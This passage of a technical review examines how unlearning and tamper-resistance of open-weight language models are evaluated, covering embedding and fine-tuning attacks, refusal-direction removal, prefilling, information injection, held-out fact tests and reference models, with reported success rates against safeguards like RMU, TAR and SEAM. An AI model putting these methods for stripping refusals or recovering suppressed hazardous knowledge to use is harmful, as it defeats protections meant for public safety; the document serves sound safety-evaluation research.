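One attack on the Who's Harry Potter model used 55 questions about the books. The original Llama-2 model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. The attack optimised one or more added embeddings until the model began its reply as if it were going to answer. The target replies did not contain the answers, so the attack could not supply them. A question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in any of the model's responses, including text decoded from intermediate layers.

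| Perturbation | 1 embedding | 5 embeddings | 20 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised separately for each question | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| The same for every question | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |

A separate search for each question can always choose the perturbation that the shared search found, so its best possible result must be at least as good. Yet the separate searches did worse in all three comparisons, and again in all three when Schwinn and colleagues decoded only the last layer. The separate searches therefore missed better attacks. The differences are small (25.5% and 30.9% are three questions apart) but consistent.

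Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the objective. The search makes an affirmative opening more probable, but optimizing the opening further does not necessarily make the answer that follows more accurate. Adding embeddings also lowered the score, because it gave the search more freedom to overfit. On TOFU, where they attacked models unlearned with gradient ascent and gradient difference, the number of embeddings made little difference.

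Schwinn and colleagues also tried the much simpler procedure of leaving each question unchanged, sampling 100 responses from the unlearned model and counting the question as answered if any response was right. The success rate was 27.8%, higher than for ten of their twelve embedding configurations. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, because the model had 100 tries at each question. Even so, an evaluator who ran only one of the ten weaker configurations would have reported less recovery than a user could get by asking repeatedly.

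### Small perturbations may contain no other prompt

Che and colleagues limited the size of their embedding and activation perturbations. These limits make the search manageable, but the perturbations then no longer include every text attack. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) describes both search spaces. A suffix attack on the text may append any m tokens from the vocabulary, while a limited embedding attack moves each existing token's embedding E(v) by at most ε. Because only the text attack adds tokens, neither space contains the other.

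Even among prompts of the same length, the limited space may contain only the original one. Another token w is within reach of token v only if

$$\|E(w) - E(v)\| \le \varepsilon$$

If ε is smaller than the distance from every token in the prompt to its nearest neighbour, no other prompt satisfies this condition. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) gives some evidence about typical distances. In its experiments on six tasks, perturbations of size 0.1 substantially changed the model's internal representations, but the closest vocabulary token to each perturbed embedding was still the original one.

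Che and colleagues' activation attack changes only the activations of the test's opening line, at layer 5. A different opening text would also have changed the question tokens' activations by that layer, because the earlier layers process the whole test. The attack cannot reproduce that effect at layer 5, even with no limit on the size of its perturbation.

Training experiments also suggest that small embedding perturbations don't cover the space of prompts. If they did, a model robust to all of them would also be robust to paraphrases. According to *MixAT* (2025), a paper on training models to refuse harmful requests, training against embedding perturbations alone protects well against such perturbations but not against paraphrased requests. So the limited attacks in a tampering suite give no upper bound, though they may still help an evaluator rank models by vulnerability to prompts, as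 Che and colleagues found.

### Fine-tuning has no containment theorem

No theorem shows that fine-tuning contains every prompt, although one recent result comes close. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved that a change to a model's weights can reproduce the effect of a prompt exactly. Suppose that a weight matrix W receives the vector z when the model reads a token without the prompt, and z_C when it reads the token with the prompt. The weight change is

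$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_C - z)\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2}$$

Multiplying out shows that (W + ΔW)z = Wz_C, so the altered matrix gives the same output without the prompt as the original gave with it. The full proof needs a second change of this kind and an adjustment to a scaling vector in every layer. Goldwaser and colleagues confirmed the result on Gemma 3 models with one billion and four billion weights. The altered models' predictions without a prompt almost perfectly matched the original models' predictions with one.

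But the formula contains z, so the change is correct only for that token. For another token with vector y, the altered matrix adds W(z_C − z) multiplied by (z·y)/‖z‖², which generally differs from the effect the prompt would have had on y. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the weights for every token the model generated. A fine-tuned model uses one set of weights for every token of every question, and the proof does not imply that one set can reproduce the effect of a prompt.

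An evaluator could make tampering attacks include every prompt attack by defining a tampering attack as fine-tuning followed by a prompt, since the fine-tuning can have zero steps. But finding the strongest attack in this class would also require finding the best prompt, the search that tampering was meant to avoid.

The search condition is also in doubt for fine-tuning. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on passages of text is a stronger attack than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, so an evaluator who used only questions would have underestimated the recoverable knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that learning rate and training length also matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how to choose modifications for estimating the worst case as an unsolved problem. It adds that, to its authors'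 knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

Che and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompting attack on 64 of 65 models is therefore an empirical pattern. Its strength depends on the number of independent observations and how close the tested prompts come to the best possible one.

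### Sixty-five models or eight methods

Suppose that fine-tuning falls below prompting on a fraction p of models, and that an evaluator tests n independent models without seeing it happen. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This value is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate. With k exceptions instead of none, the limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer exceptions would occur 5% of the time. The table gives this limit for the 2025 results under different assumptions about what counts as an independent trial.

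| Independent trials | Exceptions | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 65 models, if none had failed | 0 | 4.5% |
| 65 models, public prompting attacks | 1 | 7.1% |
| 65 models, private attack | 5 | 15.5% |
| 8 methods, ignoring the one exception | 0 | 31% |
| 8 methods, counting the exception against its method | 1 | 47% |

The rows for 65 models are too optimistic, because snapshots of the same training run resemble each other. Treating each method as a single trial probably goes too far the other way, since an early snapshot may have unlearned very little and a late one a great deal. Survey statisticians handle such cases with an effective sample size, which depends on the correlation ρ between members of the same group:

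$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the average group size, about 8.1 models per method. The effective size falls from 65 when ρ is 0 to 8 when ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, the sample is equivalent to about 14 independent trials, and seeing no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. Nobody has estimated ρ for these models.

All these limits also assume that a new unlearning method would resemble the eight that Che and colleagues tested, two of which are versions of RMU.

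The study also compared two lower bounds, a problem that testing more models would not fix. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt that five searches found, but the best possible prompt may be stronger. The margin is somewhat reassuring for seven of the eight methods, because the best tampering attack scored at least 23 percentage points higher than the best prompting attack on the method's best checkpoint. An undiscovered prompt would have to improve on the known ones by that much to overturn the result. For TAR, the margin was only seven points.

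Improvements of that size have happened. Łucki and colleagues' redesigned search added 24 points to an RMU model's score. If a better search also recovered 24 points from Che and colleagues' RMU model, where their best prompt recovered eight, the score would be 50%, below the 57% that tampering reached. The rule would hold, but the margin would shrink from 23 points to seven.

### An upper bound helps only if the attack is cheap

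With unlimited training, an attacker could teach all of biology to any capable model, even one that had never seen the subject. W(T) would then be close to 100% for every model. It would be a valid upper bound on W(P), but it would not help an evaluator tell a well-unlearned model from a badly unlearned one.

Evaluators deal with this by limiting the number of training steps in the attack. Let W_b(T) be the best score that tampering can reach with b steps. As b rises, W_b(T) is more likely to be an upper bound on W(P), but it depends less on what the model still knows. Che and colleagues' runs of 50 steps or fewer are a compromise, and no theory identifies the right number.

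Resistance can also be expressed as a cost. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it as the number of updates an attack A needs to bring its loss down to a threshold ε:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}$$

For a family of attacks, the relevant measure is the number of training steps the fastest attack needs. An attack that succeeds in 50 steps shows that this number is at most 50, but proving that it is *at least* 50 would require knowledge of every attack in the family. Counting steps therefore does not remove the problem of finding the best attack. It does make looseness in the bound visible, because readers can see how much training the attacker needed.

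*DETER* reports how much text an attacker needs to recover suppressed knowledge. Its method filters the training data and also suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's loss as they needed after filtering alone. The percentage recovered with a fixed number of tokens would not have shown the size of that difference.

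Rosati and colleagues also show how fragile a fixed budget can be. Each attention head in a transformer multiplies vectors called queries by vectors called keys. Multiplying all the query weights by α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves these products unchanged, so the model gives the same output to every prompt, apart from rounding. But gradient descent now effectively takes steps 1/α² times as large for the query weights and α² times as large for the key weights. With α at 1/24, the steps become 576 times larger for queries and 576 times smaller for keys.

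This was tested on two 6.9-billion-parameter models from an earlier study by O'Brien and colleagues, one trained on data with hazardous biology filtered out and the other on unfiltered data. The attack on each model was 293 updates of plain gradient descent on WMDP-Bio, and accuracy was averaged over three runs.

| Model | Rescaling | Updates to reach 60% training accuracy (median) | Final held-out accuracy |
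|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | α = 1/24 | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered | None | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered | α = 8 | 125 | 54.0% |

Rescaling lowered the unfiltered model's post-attack held-out accuracy by 17 points without removing any knowledge. It then appeared at least as resistant as the filtered model, though the 2.6-point gap between them is well within the four to five points of variation across runs. Rescaling the filtered model erased most of its apparent advantage.

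Rescaling cannot affect the result of any prompt, so W(P) stays the same, while the fine-tuning result can fall by 17 points. A developer could therefore push a fixed fine-tuning attack's result down, perhaps below what prompts achieve, without improving the model. An attacker who suspected this could undo the rescaling with a single pass over the weights. Rosati and colleagues' formula holds for plain gradient descent, and they note that other optimisers need separate analysis, so the effect on an attack that uses AdamW may be smaller.

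Even a tampering attack that takes little compute can give a loose upper bound on what prompting can extract. Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose last step is a linear layer, then set that layer's weights to zero and its constant term to a fixed vector. The output is now the same for every input, so no prompt can do better than guessing. But the features feeding the layer are intact, and in one version of the construction a single gradient step restores the lost ability.

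Some real models resemble this case, though they are less extreme. For representation rerouting, the method with the best unlearning score in Che and colleagues' study, tampering recovered 40 points and the best prompt recovered two. Evaluators cannot tell from those figures how much of the gap a better prompt could close.

Embedding attacks can also give loose upper bounds, for a related reason. Yu and colleagues cite proofs that a long enough string of optimised embeddings can make some transformers memorise any finite set of answers, and show that text prompts of limited length cannot do this in general. However, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that there are datasets that optimised embeddings cannot make a single-layer transformer memorise. In experiments on small prediction problems, *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*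 (2025) found that optimised embeddings improved predictions but could not adapt a model to every task, while fine-tuning was more flexible. An embedding attack therefore overshoots the best prompt by different amounts in different models.

### Attacks that need no training

In 2026, two studies of refusal safeguards tested whether resistance to fine-tuning implies resistance to attacks that take less compute. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two safeguards built to survive fine-tuning. One was a version of TAR trained to refuse harmful requests, and the other was SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. The study used two attacks that involve no training. One removes a direction associated with refusing from the weights, and the other, prefilling, supplies the first words of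 the model's reply.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied, as scored by a judge model on three sets of requests.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
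| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The lowest figure comes from a one-billion-parameter model with TAR. The summary does not fit TAR on HarmBench, which started at 29%, and the paper is inconsistent about that case, since a second table gives 77% instead of 33% for the full attack. The pattern for SEAM is much clearer. On BeaverTails, the Llama model with SEAM complied with 73% of requests after the attack, not far below the 85% for the same model without the safeguard.

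*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B; a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining; and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Combining hostile instructions with prefilling substantially increased harmful responses, as did removing refusal from the models' internal representations. The study recommends that developers test prompts, representations and weights before release.

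These results concern refusal, and a model that refuses to answer still has the knowledge. Kuo and colleagues attribute the weakness to safeguards that suppress refusal without removing the underlying knowledge. The finding should therefore carry over to unlearning methods that only suppress knowledge, but probably not to any that removed it. Łucki and colleagues' results fit this, since removing directions undid RMU completely without any training, although against NPO it did slightly less well than fine-tuning. The unlearning version of TAR largely resisted the three tampering attacks in Che and colleagues' suite that involve no training, but that model could barely write fluent text, and the suite did not include removing directions.

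Refusal scores also differ from WMDP scores because they count compliance rather than correct answers. A model that agrees to answer may still answer wrongly, so a 90-point rise in compliance need not mean a similar rise in recovered knowledge. Some attacks produce models that comply with everything but can no longer give useful help, so *TamperBench* requires attacked models to keep their general abilities.

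A defender of tampering suites can reply that the suites already cover these attacks. *TamperBench* assumes an attacker with full access to weights and internal representations, and Che and colleagues' suite includes attacks on both. Removing a direction is itself a tampering attack under the usual definition. Prefilling, which is closer to prompting, raised compliance by at most ten points on the eight-billion-parameter models. On this evidence, prompts did not beat tampering. The attack that succeeded was a different kind of tampering from the one the safeguard's designers had prepared for.

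The reply holds for the tampering suite as a whole, but not for the conservative estimate, which Che and colleagues drew from fine-tuning alone. An evaluator who treated the results of a few fine-tuning runs as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability could have passed SEAM and been badly wrong. Stronger fine-tuning would probably have exposed the weakness, since Kuo and colleagues describe fine-tuning as the most expressive class of attack and note that small adjustments to it had already defeated such safeguards. In that case, the estimate would have failed because the evaluator did not search thoroughly enough for a strong fine-tuning attack, not because fine-tuning was the wrong class of attack.

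Even the right kind of attack can underestimate what is recoverable if too few configurations are tried. Kuo and colleagues varied the layer from which they took the direction and how strongly they removed it, which gave 96 configurations for the eight-billion-parameter model. They counted a request as successful if any configuration worked. On BeaverTails, SEAM complied with 73% of requests when they tried all 96 configurations, 4% when they tried one chosen at random, and 2% with no attack. Ten configurations chosen on separate validation requests gave 70%. Che and colleagues ran their latent perturbation at only one layer.

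## Whether the attack recovers knowledge or teaches it

A badly configured attack can miss knowledge that is still in a model. An attack can also supply the answers itself, since fine-tuning text or a long prompt may contain the facts on the test. The evaluator would then count those answers as recovered, even if the model had lost everything it was supposed to lose. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, call this information injection and argue that it undermines much of the evidence against unlearning.

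### What an attack can add

Feng and colleagues first tested whether fine-tuning can raise scores on facts that the training text leaves out. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. They used Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU and so could not have known about these authors. After training on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, the model did significantly better on the others. They conclude that TOFU contains patterns that carry over from one author to the next, so an attacker who trains only on the retain set may still improve the model's score on the forget set.

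This conclusion depends on how the questions were split. The paper's argument is that each question concerns a different person, but there are ten questions per author. If the 500 questions were drawn at random, the training text would have covered about 94% of the authors, and one fact about an author can help a model guess another.

Training on false text can also raise a model's score. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite biology papers so that the advanced content was wrong, and added these papers to the last phase of training. They expected this to lower the models' scores on biology questions, but it often raised them. The incorrect papers can hardly have taught the correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers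 made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test.

WMDP-Bio has many shortcuts. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them the answer options without the questions. An attack that makes a model better at using these shortcuts will therefore appear to recover knowledge.

Prompts can add information too. Łucki and colleagues' optimised text was 100 tokens long and raised an RMU model to nearly 55% on about 1,300 questions. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed to specify that many answers with the information the text could hold:

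$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

The text was therefore long enough to encode the answers. Guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right, so the text would have needed even fewer bits than this. But the search used the answers to only six questions, which amount to 12 bits. The calculation is a good reason to distrust a long prompt optimised on the whole test, but a weak objection to Łucki and colleagues' result.

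Feng and colleagues support their case with an experiment on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They overfitted a copy of it to the WMDP-Bio test, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. Placing the prefix before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this to mean that the prefix injected knowledge.

The prefix might have carried information from the copy's memorised answers, or it may only have helped the original model, which had never unlearned anything, use what it already knew. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Since optimised text can add 14 points to a model with no suppressed knowledge, an evaluator should also run any prompting attack on the original model.

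### One attack, several scores

The result of an attack also depends on how the evaluator reads the model's answer. For a multiple-choice question, the usual method is to show the model the question with its four options, together written p, and take the letter it rates most probable:

$$\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell \mid p)$$

An alternative is to show only the question q and compare the probabilities of the four answer texts, averaged over their lengths:

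$$\arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a \mid q)$$

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning brought unlearned models back to about their original accuracy when answers were scored by letter, but not when they were scored by answer text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. With Łucki and colleagues' version of GCG, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 53.9% by letter but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer, little better than without the attack. Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning attack also recovered far more of the multiple-choice score than of the free-form score.

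The format of the fine-tuning text also affects recovery. Feng and colleagues made one model unlearn multiple-choice questions with NPO and another unlearn full papers with RMU, then fine-tuned each on retained material in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used in unlearning. An evaluator who knows how the developer did the unlearning therefore has an advantage.

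A third experiment searched for the shortest added text that makes a model produce a given answer. The result is the adversarial compression ratio (ACR), the length of the answer y divided by the length of the shortest prompt x* that produces it:

$$\text{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

A high ratio suggests that the answer came from the model, because a short prompt has little room to contain it. Feng and colleagues ran the search on 100 questions from each part of WMDP. When the model only had to pick the right letter out of four, unlearning barely reduced the success rate. When the right letter had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, both RMU and NPO reduced it sharply. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU reduced the success rate, but NPO raised it above the original model's.

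The small difference in the first task is probably an artefact, because each search could use five free tokens, which is enough to steer almost any model to the right letter. The written task is harder to interpret, because two summaries of it disagree. The median ratio on WMDP-Bio fell from 2.50 for the original model to 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU, which suggests that NPO made the answers harder to extract.

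Feng and colleagues draw two principles from these results. *Minimal information injection* means that an evaluation should add as little information to the model as possible. *Downstream task awareness* means that it should cover the ways people will actually use the model, including free-form writing. They recommend that evaluators set a fixed, published limit on the information attackers can inject and report leakage separately for each answer format. They also suggest treating memorisation as a strict test, so that a model fails at unlearning if it can still be shown to have memorised a passage it was meant to forget.

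The budget is the hardest of these to apply, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are rough. The number of tokens in a prompt limits how much information the prompt could carry, and the number of answers available to the search limits how much information the search could have gained. For Łucki and colleagues' attack, these limits are about 1,500 bits and 12 bits, respectively.

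### Testing on facts the attacker never had

An evaluator can avoid most of this uncertainty by keeping the tested facts away from the attacker. Deeb and Roger (2024) built a test on this idea in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, and Xiao and colleagues later adopted it.

Their definition of removal is strict. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let Y be the answer. If θ stands for the original weights and U for the unlearning procedure, the procedure has removed the fact only if

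$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The condition means that the unlearned weights would look no different, apart from random variation in training, if the true answer had been the other year. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. The evaluator collects facts that the model knows, chosen so that learning some of them does not help anyone guess the others.
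2. The evaluator splits them at random into a training part T and a test part V.
3. The developer makes the model unlearn both parts.
4. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T only.
5. The evaluator tests it on V.

The text in T cannot teach the answers in V. But if unlearning hid both parts in the same way, reversing the change for T should also reverse it for V. The result is a recovery rate, which compares the attacked model with the original model after the same fine-tuning:

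$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

An example with invented scores shows why the split matters. Deeb and Roger's sets divide into five groups of 157 facts, so T has 628 facts and V has 157. Suppose unlearning only suppressed the facts in one model, while a second model never learned them. The table gives the number of correct answers after an attacker has trained each model on T until it answers every question in T correctly.

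| Facts tested | Suppressed | Never learned | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| T only (628) | 628 | 628 | 628 |
| V only (157) | 110 (70%) | 49 (31%) | 125 (80%) |
| All (785) | 738 (94%) | 677 (86%) | 753 (96%) |

The two models differ clearly on V alone, where they score 70% and 31%. On all 785 facts they score 94% and 86%, so an evaluator who tested on the full set might conclude that both had recovered.

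The recovery rate for the suppressed model is 110/125, or 88%. The rate for the model that never learned the facts is 49/125, or 39%, because it guesses some answers correctly. To make zero mean no recovery, the evaluator can subtract 49 from the numerator and denominator of the first rate, which gives (110 − 49)/(125 − 49), or 80%.

Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3 8B, using gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts were the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed. This filtering cut the biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785, though most of the discarded questions were not near-duplicates. Deeb and Roger unlearned with plain sentences but attacked and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that they would not mistake a format-specific change for forgetting.

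For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept most of the model's other abilities. For RMU on the historical years, it stayed high even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25%. The need to preserve utility therefore does not explain why the facts survived.

These scores slightly overstate the attack's accuracy, because Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, tested after each of six epochs and reported the best accuracy on V. With two runs of 157 questions each, the margin of error is up to 5.5 points. Neither problem is large enough to change the main result.

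### Facts added by fine-tuning

The fourth dataset consisted of invented names with random birth years. No model could know these in advance, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned Llama 3 on them and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which probably means the attack recovered nothing from those models. A copy of the model that had never seen the birth years scored 31.2% on V after the same attack. If the original model scored about 90%, a model that knew nothing would have a recovery rate of about 35%.

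Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that unlearning can easily undo, while facts learned in pretraining are harder to remove. A developer who tests an unlearning method only on facts added by fine-tuning could therefore overestimate how well it removes pretraining knowledge.

Much of the evidence on attacks comes from TOFU, a dataset about fictitious authors that models have to learn by fine-tuning. Results such as BLADE's resistance to prompting might therefore not carry over to knowledge from pretraining. But fine-tuned facts do not always disappear. Yoon and colleagues, for example, easily restored the names of TOFU authors. Deeb and Roger also tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts. In an earlier version, some names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information, but it no longer did so after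 they corrected the names.

To check that the attack could recover well-hidden facts, they built a model in which they knew the facts had survived. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. They also had the model retain other birthdays, so that it had to hide individual facts instead of the whole subject. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forgotten birthdays from 98% to 35%, and training on T raised it to 83%.

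The test can still miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, exposing the facts in T might not expose those in V. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used to check whether a model has lost a skill such as coding, where practice on any part helps with the rest.

### A model that never saw the forget set

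When facts overlap too much to split, the evaluator can run the same attack on a model that never trained on the forget set and compare the scores. Any rise in that reference model must come from the attack. The gain that unlearning failed to prevent is then

$$\text{excess} = s\big(A(M_{\text{unlearned}})\big) - s\big(A(M_{\text{reference}})\big)$$

where A is the attack and s is the score afterwards. Hu and colleagues' untrained copy of Phi-1.5 and Chen and colleagues' reference model both served this purpose, but neither could be used for knowledge acquired in pretraining.

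Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, used image classifiers to make the comparison as clean as possible. Their main model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights and takes around three hours to train on one graphics processor, so retraining it without the forget set is easy. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 labelled training images in ten classes, and tried to make it unlearn 500 images of aeroplanes.

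A classifier trained without a typical picture of an aeroplane will still recognise it, so the reference model scores nearly 100% on such images, which makes them useless for the test. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore chose atypical images, which a model can usually label correctly only if it has trained on them. The reference model labelled just under half of these correctly.

Several methods also left accuracy on the forgotten images near 50%, apparently matching the reference model. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on the retained images alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% for the most vulnerable methods, which included circuit breaking, random relabelling and SCRUB (which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones). The reference model, which had never seen those images, stayed at about 50%, so the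 difference must come from traces of the original training.

The result also held when the forgotten images came from all ten classes. When Siddiqui and colleagues included 10 and then 100 of the forgotten aeroplanes in the fine-tuning data, the reference model's accuracy on the remaining ones rose a little. That gain came from teaching, and without the reference model an evaluator would have counted it as recovery.

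They also replaced the retained images with test images that the model had never trained on. Recovery was somewhat weaker, especially when the mix contained few or no forgotten images. Seeing some of its training examples again seems to help a model recover others. The finding is strong for image classifiers, but it may not extend to knowledge of a subject like biology, which is more complex than the label of an unusual photograph.

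For a language model, the reference is far more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 GPU hours, and their computing contract for the project cost $476,000. They removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, about 8% of the pretraining data. A weaker version used a classifier to readmit some of these documents in the last phase of training. They were studying filtering as a safeguard, but their filtered models can also serve as references for unlearning. These references are approximate because the filters may have missed some relevant text and discarded some harmless text.

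The table gives their accuracy on WMDP-Bio before any attack. "Shortcut questions" are the 405 that all three larger models answered correctly without seeing the question, and "other questions" are the remaining 868.

| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

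These models thus score about 40% on the full test when they don't know the subject, not the 25% expected from guessing. Unlearned models that score 25% do worse than models that hardly studied the subject, so part of any rise after an attack may only restore their ability to exploit shortcuts. If Llama-3-8B-Instruct would also score 40% without knowing the subject, the best attack on Che and colleagues' RMU model would have recovered 17 of 30 points, or 57%, instead of 70%, and TAR's score of 36% after the attack would be no evidence of recovery. The true baseline for Llama-3-8B-Instruct is unknown because nobody has trained a version of it without the biology.

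O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered model did badly only because it was less familiar with multiple-choice questions. They trained both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 such questions from MMLU, with biology removed. Both models' accuracy on the non-shortcut questions rose by about two points, so the gap of roughly ten points between them remained.

### How slowly a model learns the subject

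The filtered models also give an idea of how much an attack can teach. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They estimate that the filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times better than models protected by circuit breaking after ordinary training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

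If 10,000 steps on relevant papers teach so little to a model that lacks the knowledge, Che and colleagues' far shorter attacks can hardly have taught their models biology from scratch. Most of the gain from those attacks must have been recovered facts or test-taking ability. The models and some of the learning rates differed, so this comparison supports Che and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't establish how much of each attack's gain was knowledge.

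One attack worked surprisingly well on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues optimised a perturbation of the activations on 32 held-out questions, and it raised multiple-choice scores. The attack failed when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. They suspect that the perturbation taught the model general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An evaluator with only the multiple-choice score would have reported that the filtered model still held knowledge it had probably never acquired.

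### Answers in the prompt

A model that knows nothing about a subject can still answer questions about a passage it is given. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract containing the answer.

The filtered models did well on the open-book version, but these scores would be meaningless as a test of unlearning because the answers came from the prompt. Circuit breaking, by contrast, impaired the models' ability to use the passage, so they did badly even though the passage contained the answers. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the open-book prompt, every safeguard failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

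Comparing the two versions can help interpret a low closed-book score. A model that fails without the passage but answers well with it is not blocking the topic, so it may lack the knowledge. A model that fails both versions may be suppressing knowledge it still has, but it could also lack the knowledge and be unable to use the passage, as with the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues also trained with circuit breaking.

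### When teaching is part of the danger

Feng and colleagues' first principle is the right one for testing a claim that unlearning *removed* knowledge. Evaluators can apply it with held-out facts or a reference model never trained on the target knowledge. A developer who has to erase someone's personal data should not fail a test because an attacker put the same data back into the model.

The principle fits less well when the weights are public and the knowledge is dangerous. Someone who wants a model that can help with a weapon does not care whether its knowledge survived unlearning or came from fine-tuning text. If a day of training on available papers produces such a model, the release is risky even if unlearning was perfect. The evaluator should then report the full score after the attack, along with the data and computing the attack used. The reference model is still useful for judging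 whether better unlearning could have made any difference.

The cost of teaching a model depends mainly on the data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. But building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. An evaluator who trains on a ready-made expert collection may therefore overstate what an attacker without one could do. An attacker who already has the relevant documents gains less from the model. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which people can use without a language model.

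If a developer uses fine-tuning to estimate what API users could extract with prompts, some accidental teaching makes the estimate too high, which is the safer error. Subtracting the reference model's score could make it too low. Suppose fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's score to 55% and the reference model's to 45%. The ten-point difference estimates what unlearning left behind, but a good prompt can also improve test-taking, so the cautious estimate for prompting is still 55%.

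## Attack settings and scoring in a standard suite

A model's score on a suite depends on how the evaluator set up each attack and combined the results. *TamperBench*, a toolkit and benchmark, covers 21 open-weight models and nine tampering attacks. For eight of the attacks, it tried 40 combinations of settings on every model, then reduced the results of these 6,720 attacks to one or two figures per model.

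A single formula can describe the reduction:

$$R(m) = \underset{a}{\mathrm{agg}}\ \max_{c \in C_a}\big\{\, s(m_{a,c}) \;:\; U(m_{a,c}) \ge (1-\beta)\,U(m) \,\big\}$$

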